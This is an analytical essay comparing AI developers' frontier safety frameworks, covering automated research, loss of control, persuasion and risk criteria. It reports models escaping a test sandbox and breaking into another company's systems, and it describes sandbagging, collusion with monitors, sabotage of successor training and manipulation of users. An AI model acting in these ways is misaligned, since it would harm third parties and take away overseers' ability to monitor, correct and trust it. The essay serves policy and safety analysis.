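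These figures show great skill, but they are not enough to establish that the model met OpenAI's definition of "Critical", which requires it to find and exploit unknown flaws without human help. They do not show how much of the work the researchers did.

Anthropic also reserves its strongest cyber capabilities for vetted customers, who can use Claude Mythos 5.1 through its verification programme. A customer choosing between Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Cyber would face similar checks, but could not use the two companies' frameworks to compare how dangerous the models are, because only OpenAI's framework has a cyber scale.

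## How did autonomy become automated AI research and loss of control?

The autonomy section of Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, dealt mainly with models that replicate themselves. Of the twelve developers that METR compared in December 2025, only Magic listed replication as a separate danger. Six, including Magic, covered automated AI research. A few listed loss of control, or misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

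### From replication to research

Of the three companies that published first, Anthropic was the first to drop its replication threshold. In October 2024 it announced a new version of its policy with two main thresholds, one for CBRN weapons and one for autonomous AI research. A model would cross the research threshold if it could independently do complex research tasks that normally need human expertise. Anthropic feared that such a model could speed up AI development unpredictably, until new risks appeared faster than the company could deal with them. It therefore planned stricter security for the research threshold, possibly ASL-4 or higher, than for the weapons threshold, which required ASL-3.

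Anthropic made replication a "checkpoint". A reader commenting on the announcement objected that early signs of replication had previously been enough to put a model at ASL-3, while the checkpoint committed Anthropic only to examining the model more closely. The reader considered automated research much more dangerous than replication, and asked why Anthropic had replaced a lower threshold with a higher one. Anthropic had explained why it added research but not why it demoted replication.

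If models learn to replicate before they can do advanced research, the old threshold would have given an earlier warning. But a model running unnoticed on a rented server may do little harm by itself, whereas Anthropic warns in its current policy that automated AI research alone could make all the other threats it lists develop very quickly.

OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it divided its "model autonomy" category into three. It kept AI self-improvement as a tracked category and moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to its research categories. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. Four closely match the Frontier Model Forum's, and the fifth is that tests can measure the capability. OpenAI argued that self-improvement poses a distinct danger because it could cause a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities that would be hard to follow and perhaps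 impossible to reverse. Self-improvement also needs different tests from the other two capabilities. OpenAI considered the threat models for long-range autonomy and replication too immature to justify tracking those capabilities, but thought both might qualify later.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that these were distinct threats but strongly disliked the demotion. He thought autonomy was emerging rapidly, and cited results from RepliBench, a new replication benchmark, as a sign that models were already close to replicating themselves. His objection exposes a weakness in OpenAI's reasoning, because an immature threat model is a good reason to do more research but doesn't make the danger more distant.

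OpenAI also defined replication narrowly. The category covers a model that can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources, and that commits crimes adding up to severe harm, all without using abilities from a tracked category. A model that spread by breaking into servers would therefore count under cybersecurity. Anthropic's 2023 replication tests involved a lot of hacking, so much of what Anthropic originally called replication would fall outside OpenAI's category.

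### The return of the disobedient model

Automated research is dangerous even if the model does exactly what its developers want. Starting in 2025, several developers also added thresholds or categories for models that might act against their developers' intentions.

In 2024, Google DeepMind named misaligned AI as a possible addition to its framework. METR found that by December 2025 the framework had separate sets of thresholds for misuse, machine learning R&D and misalignment. These thresholds describe what a model can do, but the danger from misalignment also depends on what it tends to do, so a capability threshold can only mark the point where good behaviour starts to matter.

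The third version of Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are at least moderately able to pursue goals and hide what they are doing. The danger is sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence staff use to judge whether those successors are safe.

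Whether a model crosses this threshold depends partly on how people use it, so no test of the model alone could settle the question. The same model might stay below the threshold at a company that lets it only answer customers' questions, but cross it at a company that lets it write training code and analyse safety tests.

Anthropic recommends that any developer at this threshold make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first, the developer could argue that its models are incapable of it. As the models improve, it would also need internal restrictions, code review, monitoring and evidence that the models do not tend to deceive people. Anthropic itself plans to publicly describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. It expects to meet the recommended standard but does not guarantee it, because models may become better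 at detecting and manipulating tests.

Meta added loss of control to its framework in April 2026. The following month, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU. Under this framework, loss of control includes both a model that its developer cannot reliably direct or shut down and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The second can happen without the first, since a model could steal money while its developer could still shut it down.

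OpenAI said the older Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The company therefore names loss of control as a risk in its legal document, but in its main safety framework it treats several of the abilities that could lead to loss of control as subjects for research.

### The present versions side by side

The next table shows automated AI research and loss of control separately. The entries for Microsoft, Amazon, Magic, xAI, Naver, G42, Cohere and NVIDIA come from METR's December 2025 comparison.

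| Developer | Automated AI research | A model acting outside human control |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Own threshold | Own threshold, for sabotage in high-stakes settings |
| OpenAI | Tracked category, two thresholds | Long-range autonomy, replication, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, as research categories |
| Google DeepMind | Shares a domain with misalignment | Shares a domain with machine learning R&D |
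| Microsoft | Part of "advanced autonomy" | Other forms of advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | Own category | No category |
| Magic | Own category | Autonomous replication |
| xAI | No category | Loss of control |
| Meta | No category of its own | Loss of control |
| Naver | No category | Loss of control |
| NVIDIA | No category | Level of autonomy helps determine which risks apply |
| G42, Cohere | No category | No category |

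OpenAI's other two research categories in the right-hand column concern a model's honesty towards the people testing and supervising it. Sandbagging means performing differently in a test than in real use, which could make any other evaluation misleading. OpenAI plans to respond by using tests that overcome sandbagging or by assuming that the model is more capable than its scores suggest. Undermining safeguards includes a model deceiving its overseers, colluding with other models that monitor it, and planting flaws in the safeguards' code.

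xAI lists loss of control without listing automated research, and METR notes that it relies on quantitative thresholds. Developers cannot observe loss of control safely in advance, so any number has to come from something else that they can measure, such as how often a model lies. An honest model could still cause serious harm by pursuing the wrong goal, and a model that lies on a test may have no ability to escape. The score is useful only to the extent that the two go together.

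Meta's first framework instead mentioned automated research as something that could improve a model's other capabilities. On that view, a developer could manage the danger by testing for the resulting biological and cyber capabilities, provided the tests keep up with them. Anthropic and OpenAI worry that the tests will not keep up, because a model that greatly speeds up research also shortens the time to design tests and build safeguards. Whether automated research deserves its own category depends largely on whether faster research is a danger in itself.

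Cohere and G42 have no category for automated AI research or loss of control. NVIDIA considers a model's level of autonomy when deciding which risks are relevant, so autonomy can make a product riskier without being a separate danger.

### How fast is too fast?

OpenAI rates a model "High" in self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. It rates a model "Critical" if either the model is a research agent better than any human scientist, or it sustains, for several months, a pace at which an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

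OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks at the old one. It calls this second test a "lagging indicator". After three months at one leap every four weeks, the company would have made about three leaps before the test confirmed that it had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's current research threshold can also be crossed in two ways. The first is if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The second is if AI progress became twice as fast and automation was a plausible main cause. Anthropic compares the new pace with both the pace it would have expected and the fastest progress it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

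Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and methods become three times as efficient, so the "effective" scale of training grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At twice that pace, which is Anthropic's threshold, a year would bring two years of progress and the factor would be 9² = 81. At five times the normal pace, as in OpenAI's test, it would be 9⁵ = 59,049. The companies measure progress differently, so the comparison is rough, but on this measure Anthropic's threshold would arrive much earlier than OpenAI's "Critical" level.

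Anthropic's current threshold, however, looks much harder to reach than its 2024 one. A model could meet the 2024 standard, independently completing complex research tasks, long before it could replace every researcher in the company. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. The current threshold also covers fields such as energy and robotics, but Anthropic tests only for AI research, because models are likely to be strong there and progress is easier to assess.

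The companies' responses also differ. Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development work, use other AI systems to search those logs for suspicious behaviour, and systematically test its models' alignment. For self-improvement at the "High" level, OpenAI requires only security controls. It explicitly requires safeguards against a misaligned model only for "High" cyber capability. Yet a model that assists every researcher would have the kind of access that worries Anthropic.

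### One danger or several?

Automated research, replication and misalignment are separate categories because they need different tests and safeguards. A developer can measure automated research partly by tracking how fast its own staff work. To test for replication, it has to set the model tasks such as acquiring a server and installing a copy of itself. Misalignment is harder to test because a model may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. Among the safeguards, better security keeps thieves from taking a model that speeds up research, but it does not stop that model from sabotaging its developer.

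There are therefore at least three dangers: research that moves too fast, a model that can survive on its own, and a model that works against the people in charge of it. Long-range autonomy is better understood as an ability that makes several dangers worse. OpenAI defines it as performing, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to carry out a threat such as a cyberattack.

The distinctions fade at higher levels of capability. OpenAI's main concern about "Critical" self-improvement is that new capabilities would appear too quickly for people to keep control. Anthropic recommends stricter versions of its sabotage safeguards at the research threshold, because by then AI systems might be doing much of the analysis that its risk assessments rely on. A developer would have to consider whether those systems had manipulated the evidence. Google DeepMind puts research and misalignment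 in one domain, which makes sense for such models but could obscure the differences between weaker ones.

### The dispute over long-range autonomy

OpenAI's division of the category became a practical problem in February 2026, when the company first treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as "High" for cybersecurity. Safety experts accused OpenAI of skipping required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only when a model had high cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated. The Fortune article *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reported both positions.

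The disagreement comes from the layout of a table in OpenAI's framework. One column describes the risk at each threshold, and the next lists the safeguards. For "High" cyber capability, the safeguards column requires protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal deployment and doesn't mention autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" are in the risk column, where OpenAI describes how a model might bypass sandboxes (closed environments for running it safely) or monitoring.

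OpenAI's interpretation is partly reasonable, because it calls the listed measures "risk-specific", and a safeguard against a particular risk may be unnecessary when that risk is absent. But the critics' reading of the safeguards column is plainer. Elsewhere, the framework lists arguments that a company might use to show that a misaligned model is safe enough, and the first is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. This suggests that OpenAI could have satisfied both readings by making that argument in a formal safeguards report and having its Safety Advisory Group review the evidence, rather than treating the requirement as inapplicable.

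Long-range autonomy was also a difficult condition to use because OpenAI had set no threshold for it. OpenAI had made it a research category because the threat model was immature. A model could therefore be exempt from a safeguard because it had not shown an ability that OpenAI had not yet decided how to judge. This was weak evidence that the model lacked the ability, since the method for demonstrating it was still being developed.

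OpenAI revealed in July that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nolan reported that the models had operated independently for days. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, the watchdog group behind the February complaint, argued that OpenAI's earlier defence no longer held. He said the models clearly had long-range autonomy, so the company should be able to point to the safeguards.

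In a general reply to Fortune, OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with external advisers. The requirement was meant to protect OpenAI's ability to contain and monitor its models, and a test of hacking ability is one of the likeliest places for a model to threaten that ability. OpenAI could still have argued that the requirement covers large-scale internal deployment and that a test is not deployment. The models were also in a closed environment, which is a safeguard, although it failed.

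Other critics argued that the models had already reached the "Critical" cyber level. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the definition and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Johnson thought a plain reading supported the critics but saw room for doubt, because the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels" and the attack might not have included the most severe kind.

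OpenAI effectively rejected the critics' view on 1 September, when it called Astra, a different model, the first to reach "Critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained the rating as the ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That explanation leaves out the phrase about severity that Johnson's doubt rested on. The case for rating the July model "Critical" is stronger under this looser description than under the framework's exact words.

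### OpenAI starts again

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. OpenAI wanted stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company presented the changes as a broader response to more capable models, not just a reaction to the breach.

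OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so had not been monitoring it, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. This matters for the dispute over misalignment safeguards because an if-then policy works only if the company recognises the danger in time. If safeguards begin only after a company judges a model to be dangerous, a company that underestimates the model will also lack the monitoring that might have revealed its mistake.

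OpenAI's new monitoring system uses classifiers, programs that examine a model's internal activity as it processes each piece of text. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, using about 20% more computing power. The Next Web reported that OpenAI now requires the system during all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as Sol. The rule depends on a model's overall capability, so nobody has to decide first whether the model has long-range autonomy.

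OpenAI said outside organisations would take part in the revision. In July, it had dissolved the preparedness team responsible for the old framework, a step it described as streamlining.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, meaning an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI called this standard aspirational and was still working on a framework to codify it. The idea resembles the "strong argument" that Anthropic recommends, and shifts attention from whether a model has crossed a particular threshold to whether its developer can justify continuing the run.

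On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped the company's practices by stage rather than by risk category: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release. If the new framework is organised the same way, a model's stage could determine when misalignment safeguards apply, whatever its cyber rating.

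Twelve days later OpenAI proposed that the whole industry limit how far AI can surpass human abilities until developers show they have sufficient safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its models, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI suggested setting common benchmarks with measures such as perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. If a model always gives the correct piece a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4.

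Developers could use perplexity as a shared measure of general progress without agreeing on whether autonomy is one danger or three. It would not show whether anyone can monitor the model, so the limit would still need separate evidence about oversight. OpenAI also had a commercial reason for wanting common rules. It had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and A News reported that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing alone.

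OpenAI had apparently not published a new Preparedness Framework by the start of December 2026. CNA reported that the company was still using the old "High" and "Critical" ratings when it released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. The April 2025 version therefore seems to remain in force, including the table whose two columns led OpenAI and its critics to different conclusions.

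## Why did persuasion drop out of some lists and enter others?

Developers divide autonomy into different categories, but they disagree about whether to track persuasion at all. OpenAI tracked it from December 2023 until April 2025. Google DeepMind left it out of its first framework, then added it in September 2025 under the name harmful manipulation. Neither company tracked it during the five months in between.

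### OpenAI's scale

OpenAI compared a model's output with increasingly effective kinds of human persuasion, and gave a reason for each level.

| Level | What the model can produce | OpenAI's reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Content as persuasive as a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
| Medium | Content as persuasive as a typical opinion piece, or a talk with a randomly chosen person | Like hiring a large, very cheap, moderately skilled workforce |
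| High | Content as persuasive as a person who can change opinion across a country | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Content that can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

The gap between medium and high is wide. Most professional persuaders, such as trial lawyers and good fundraisers, are more persuasive than a typical opinion piece but could not persuade a whole country. A national leader's influence also depends on fame, office and access to an audience, which a test of written arguments cannot measure.

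A "High" rating would have blocked release until safeguards brought the risk down to medium. In OpenAI's worked example, the company would also protect the model's weights from foreign disinformation groups. Chief executive Sam Altman seemed to think a model could reach this level fairly soon. The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* quoted him as expecting AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before" it had superhuman general intelligence.

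OpenAI's sample tests covered actions as well as opinions. Some measured whether a model could get people to donate to charity, install a browser extension or enter their login details on a fake site. Another measured whether a biology laboratory would approve subtly dangerous research proposals written by the model. The most ambitious gave people a digital "friend" for long-term conversations and compared its effect on their political beliefs with that of a human friend.

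### What the tests found

OpenAI's first detailed results were for GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI measured how the model's articles and chatbot conversations affected people's opinions on political topics, compared with articles by professional writers. The model was not more persuasive than the writers overall, but it was in three of twelve cases. That put its text slightly above the threshold for medium risk. GPT-4o scored low in every other category, so its persuasion score made its overall rating medium.

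The voice version's persuasion rating stayed at low. OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not close and measured changes in their party preferences. The model's audio clips had 78% of the effect of clips by humans, and conversations with it had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. In a second survey a week later, the effects were 0.8% for conversations and −0.72% for clips. The debriefing, in which participants heard the opposing side, came after this second survey, so it cannot explain why so little effect remained.

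Later models also received a medium rating, but on different tests.

| Model | Persuasion rating | A notable result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Medium for text, low for voice | Beat professional writers in 3 of 12 cases |
| o1 | Medium | Beat human arguments about 80–90% of the time |
| o3-mini | Medium | Same range as o1 on the same test |
| Deep research | Medium | Strong arguments, but too slow for mass campaigns |
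| GPT-4.5 | Medium | Got another model to pay it in 57% of conversations |

The human arguments came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. As OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) explains, the company collected replies that had proved persuasive, had models answer the same posts, and asked human evaluators to score both from 1 to 5. A model's "percentile" was the probability that a randomly chosen reply from it would score higher than a human one. OpenAI would have called a result above 95% clearly superhuman.

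The evaluators in this test judged how persuasive an argument looked, and looking persuasive is easier than changing the mind of someone who holds the opposite view. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored between about 80% and 90%, so the published range does not show whether newer models were more persuasive. A second test, in which people chose between political posts by two models, found little difference between them. Without its safeguards, o1 won 47.1% of comparisons with GPT-4o. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* reported 53.3% for o1.

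Two other tests had no human targets. In MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist and tries to get money from GPT-4o, which has $100 to spend. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports that GPT-4.5 obtained a payment most often, usually by asking for only two or three dollars. Deep research, a system for writing long reports, persuaded its target less often but took more in total, 21% of all the money available. The ranking of the two models therefore depends on whether one measures how often they got money or how much they got.

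In MakeMeSay, the tested model must get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword without arousing suspicion. GPT-4.5 won 72% of the time and deep research 24%. The game can show that a model is good at steering a conversation, but people may be harder or easier to fool than GPT-4o.

By early 2025 OpenAI was reconsidering how it tested persuasion. It wrote that persuasion in the real world also depends on how someone personalises the content, distributes it, and presents it over time. The influence operations it had found on its platform often relied on repeated exposure or emotional attachment. The digital-friend test could have measured some of this, but OpenAI did not list it among the tests for o1, o3-mini, deep research or GPT-4.5.

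### Why OpenAI removed the category

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and did not make it a research category. OpenAI said that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and that persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria. Those criteria centre on severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

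The definition of harm does not by itself explain why OpenAI dropped persuasion. In 2023 the company included persuasion under nearly the same threshold, which was hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the death or severe harm of many people. OpenAI did not say whether it had changed its mind about how much harm persuasion could do, or whether persuasion had failed one of the new criteria, such as measurability.

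OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and through limits on using its products for political campaigns or lobbying. OpenAI would also continue to investigate misuse, including influence operations. It supported technical standards and state laws on content provenance, meaning ways to show where a piece of media came from. Provenance can expose a fake video, but it does little to protect someone who is persuaded by an AI they already know is an AI.

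Most of these measures predate the removal. OpenAI's *Deep research*, published while persuasion was still a tracked category, lists monitoring for persuasion risks, investigations of influence operations, and training the model to refuse political persuasion tasks. Removing the category therefore mainly ended the pre-release assessment and the promise to hold back a model rated "High". No model in the table above had been rated that high, so the removal lifted no restriction on them.

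Social engineering and deception, which were part of the old category, also survived elsewhere in the new framework. OpenAI mentions social engineering under long-range autonomy and deception under undermining safeguards, which are both research categories. OpenAI dropped the part about elections, propaganda and public opinion.

Reactions at the time were mixed. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) quoted Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, who called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at several policy institutes, argued that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, to people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. Her objection is in effect to OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which harm to children would meet only if thousands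 of them were gravely injured.

Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, thought it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their models were getting closer to it. OpenAI's persuasion ratings do not show its models getting closer, since they stayed at medium from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. But medium covered a wide range of ability, and the tests changed from model to model, so the steady rating is poor evidence that persuasive ability had stopped growing.

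A safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously, told Goldman and Kahn that using the terms of service to address persuasion was reasonable. He considered persuasion hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Research from Cornell and MIT, which Goldman and Kahn also mention, illustrates this ambiguity. Conversations with chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories, but the same skill could be used to spread those theories, and a capability test would give both uses the same score.

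### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented the revision as part of staying ahead of emerging risks. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025) described the concern as models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations. This reason is precautionary, so it applies even if no current model can do this.

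According to *DeepMind Expands Frontier Safety Framework with New AI Risk Domains*, a model reaches the threshold if its manipulative abilities could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts. This excludes most everyday persuasion, including isolated successes, slight shifts in opinion, and low-stakes changes such as a new taste in shoes. However, none of the threshold's terms is defined numerically.

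OpenAI's scale had compared models with human persuaders, while Google DeepMind's new definition is based on the effect on the audience. A model could match an excellent human speaker and still fall short of Google DeepMind's threshold, because excellent speakers often fail to change what people believe. A model with ordinary arguments might reach it by persisting, using what it knows about each user and holding millions of conversations.

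In March 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold "exploratory". The company also described experiments for measuring manipulation, in which researchers record each participant's attitude and then randomly assign the participant to one of three groups: no AI, a model with explicit steering, or a model with non-explicit steering. Afterwards they measure the attitude again, give the participant a chance to act on it, and explain the study.

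The experiments measure how well manipulation works (efficacy) and how readily a model resorts to it (propensity). Propensity matters because a model might manipulate people without being asked. Yet the framework treats manipulation as a misuse risk. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 edition, groups it with CBRN weapons and cyber attack. A model that manipulated people for its own ends would fit better under misalignment.

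NVIDIA is the only other developer in METR's December 2025 comparison that lists persuasion. It names "persuasion and manipulation" as a potential risk for frontier models, but which risks apply depends on a model's capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy. A model built to talk to customers would presumably need closer scrutiny for manipulation than one built to design chips. NVIDIA sets no capability threshold for persuasion, so it is unclear from its entry how persuasive a model would have to be before the company treated it as dangerous.

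### Can one model's persuasion cause a catastrophe?

OpenAI originally argued that a model can hold millions of one-to-one conversations for very little money. But persuasion causes harm through the decisions of many people, who also hear from friends, newspapers and rival campaigns, some of which also use AI.

Suppose an election has 10 million voters and the leading candidate is ahead by one percentage point, or 100,000 votes. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two, so just over 50,000 switches would reverse the result. If a campaign uses an AI model to reach 1 million of the leader's supporters and converts 2% of them, 20,000 switch. A model twice as persuasive would convert 40,000, which is still too few. If the original model reached 3 million supporters, it would convert 60,000, enough to reverse the result.

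In this example the deciding factor is reach, which depends on money, platforms and access to voters. That supports OpenAI's view that the problem is partly one for society. But the model also matters, because cheap conversation makes greater reach affordable. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's assessment of deep research, which produced good arguments but was too slow and had usage limits too tight to be a good tool for mass persuasion.

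Even a stolen election might not count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition, unless it led to mass injury or enormous economic loss. It could count under Shevlane and colleagues' broader definition, which included disruption to the social and political order. Developers using different definitions could therefore disagree about whether to track persuasion, even if they agreed on how much a model could influence voters.

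Persuading only a few people could also lead to catastrophe. A model might talk an employee into copying its weights, or laboratory staff into making something dangerous. OpenAI's 2023 sample tests covered both cases, and either could contribute to harm that clearly meets OpenAI's definition. However, a developer could handle such cases by including social engineering in its cyber, biological and autonomy threat models, without a separate persuasion category.

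OpenAI's published tests show that its models could match ordinary human writers by late 2024, but the tests are only indirect evidence about catastrophe. People in an experiment have usually agreed to pay attention, while voters can stop reading. Experiments that compare one persuader with another also don't reproduce an election, in which both sides compete for the same person for months. The real effect could be smaller for these reasons, or larger if people form long emotional attachments to chatbots, which short experiments would miss.

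### Testing before release or watching afterwards

Developers can measure how a conversation changes attitudes and actions before they release a model, and Google DeepMind's experiments are designed to do so, but they cannot easily measure what happens when someone uses a model to influence a whole population for a year. The argument that persuasion cannot be measured before release is therefore only partly right. Ethics also limits the tests. OpenAI chose states without close Senate races, which reduced the chance of affecting an election but left close races, the most important setting, unstudied.

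Biological risk is also hard to measure, because no developer can test whether a novice would release a pathogen. Developers instead measure steps toward that outcome, often get ambiguous results, and keep the category anyway. Difficulty of measurement alone is therefore a weak reason for dropping persuasion. It is a better reason if the factors that tests leave out, mainly distribution and time, matter more than the model's ability, as OpenAI seemed to believe by February 2025.

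Developers can observe some of those missing factors by monitoring how people use a model after release. They can see hundreds of accounts producing similar political messages, a pattern that no test of a single conversation would reveal. But developers can monitor only the systems they run. If a developer publishes a model's weights, or someone steals them, others can use the model without being monitored. A single manipulative conversation may also look like ordinary advice, and people may already have voted by the time investigators recognise a campaign.

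A developer can both test for persuasion and monitor for it, as OpenAI did for over a year. A test before release shows whether a new model is much more persuasive than the last one, and so how closely the developer needs to monitor it. Without that test, the developer may first learn of a large increase in persuasive ability from its effects on users.

### What the opposite moves imply

Within about five months, one of the two companies dropped persuasion from its list and the other added it, though both framed their policies around severe harm. No public discovery in that time explains the difference. They disagreed about what kinds of damage count, how much of the damage depends on the model, and whether a rough threshold is better than none. Better experiments could settle how much depends on the model, but the other two questions are matters of judgement.

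The companies disagree less about persuasion than their lists suggest. In practice, they differ mainly over whether a persuasive model should ever have to wait for stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI never claimed that persuasion was harmless, and it still restricts political uses of its products. Its separate compliance document covers harmful manipulation, as does the EU Code of Practice. Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, which it calls exploratory.

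Developers have not settled whether persuasion belongs on the list. Biological weapons and cyber attack remained in both frameworks throughout, so the reversal does not undermine agreement on the core risks. But it does show that whether a leading developer lists persuasion is weak evidence of how dangerous persuasion is. Someone who treated OpenAI's list as the industry's considered view would have counted persuasion among the four main catastrophic risks in March 2025 and dropped it in May, although the published evidence had hardly changed.

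## Did developers reach the list by independent analysis?

Biological weapons and cyber attack form the stable core of the list. The simplest explanation is that these dangers are real and fairly easy to find, so any competent team that asks how an AI model could cause a catastrophe will identify them.

There is a good case that developers reached the list independently. A language model supplies expert knowledge, writes software and increasingly operates computers by itself, but it cannot supply uranium, factories or soldiers. It therefore adds most to dangers where an attacker mainly lacks skill, and only a few of those let a small group kill thousands of people. A pathogen multiplies after its release, and malicious code copies itself to other machines with almost no effort. AI research is similar, because a system that improves AI systems adds to its own effect. Someone who had never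 read a safety framework could reason from these facts to the three categories that METR finds most often.

Developers could also borrow the idea of a separate class of extreme risks from other fields. The UK's National Risk Register, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. Nuclear energy, finance and national security all reserve exceptional precautions for some risks. An analyst who applied the same distinction to AI would set aside most everyday harms at the first step.

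If developers reasoned this way, they should be able to state the rule they used, and others who apply it should get roughly the same list.

### The published criteria

The table compares the Forum's four features with OpenAI's five criteria for tracked categories and with Meta's four, as the Future of Life Institute summarises them in a comparison of company policies.

| Frontier Model Forum (June 2025) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Meta (2025) |
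|---|---|---|
| Credibility: a credible path to extreme harm, even an unlikely one | Plausible: an identifiable causal path to severe harm | Plausible |
| Severity and scale: severe harm to many people, or tens of billions of dollars in damage | Severe: thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Catastrophic |
| Heightened marginal risk: the model adds danger beyond existing tools | Net new: existing tools, such as those of 2021, could not produce the outcome as described | Net new |
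| Velocity and irreversibility: the harm is instant or potentially irreversible | Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly remedy it | Irreparable |
| No equivalent | Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for the harm | No equivalent |

The rules overlap heavily, but OpenAI's threshold for economic harm is about ten times the Forum's. A cyber attack that cost $50 billion and injured nobody would therefore be severe enough for the Forum but not for OpenAI. OpenAI counts an outcome as "net new" if it was not possible with existing tools at that scale, for that kind of attacker or at that cost, so a crime that already exists can qualify if it becomes cheap enough to commit.

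OpenAI's other criteria describe the danger itself, while measurability depends on how far research on the danger has progressed. A danger could fail this criterion because nobody understands it well, which is not a reason to worry about it less.

### Five dangers under OpenAI's test

OpenAI has not published a danger-by-danger assessment. The entries below are one reasonable reading of its criteria.

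| Danger | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable | OpenAI's decision in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Indirectly | Yes | Yes, for novices | Yes | Tracked |
| Nuclear weapons | Doubtful | Not without classified information | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Research category |
| Persuasion | Yes | For single conversations | Depends on what counts as harm | Yes, on cost | Depends on the case | Removed |
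| Automated AI research | Yes | The speed of research, but not the harm | Only through other dangers | Yes | Possibly | Tracked |
| Large-scale discrimination | Yes | Yes | Depends on scale | Only in scale | Mostly no | Not listed |

Biological weapons meet the criteria most easily. OpenAI expects that a new agent comparable to the worst known ones could kill millions of people, and that society would have few safeguards against it. The main doubt is whether the risk can be measured. OpenAI tests a model's knowledge of five stages of making a weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. It also tests whether the model can use relevant tools, for instance to order materials online. These tests cover steps towards a weapon, so OpenAI has to judge whether they track the harm closely enough.

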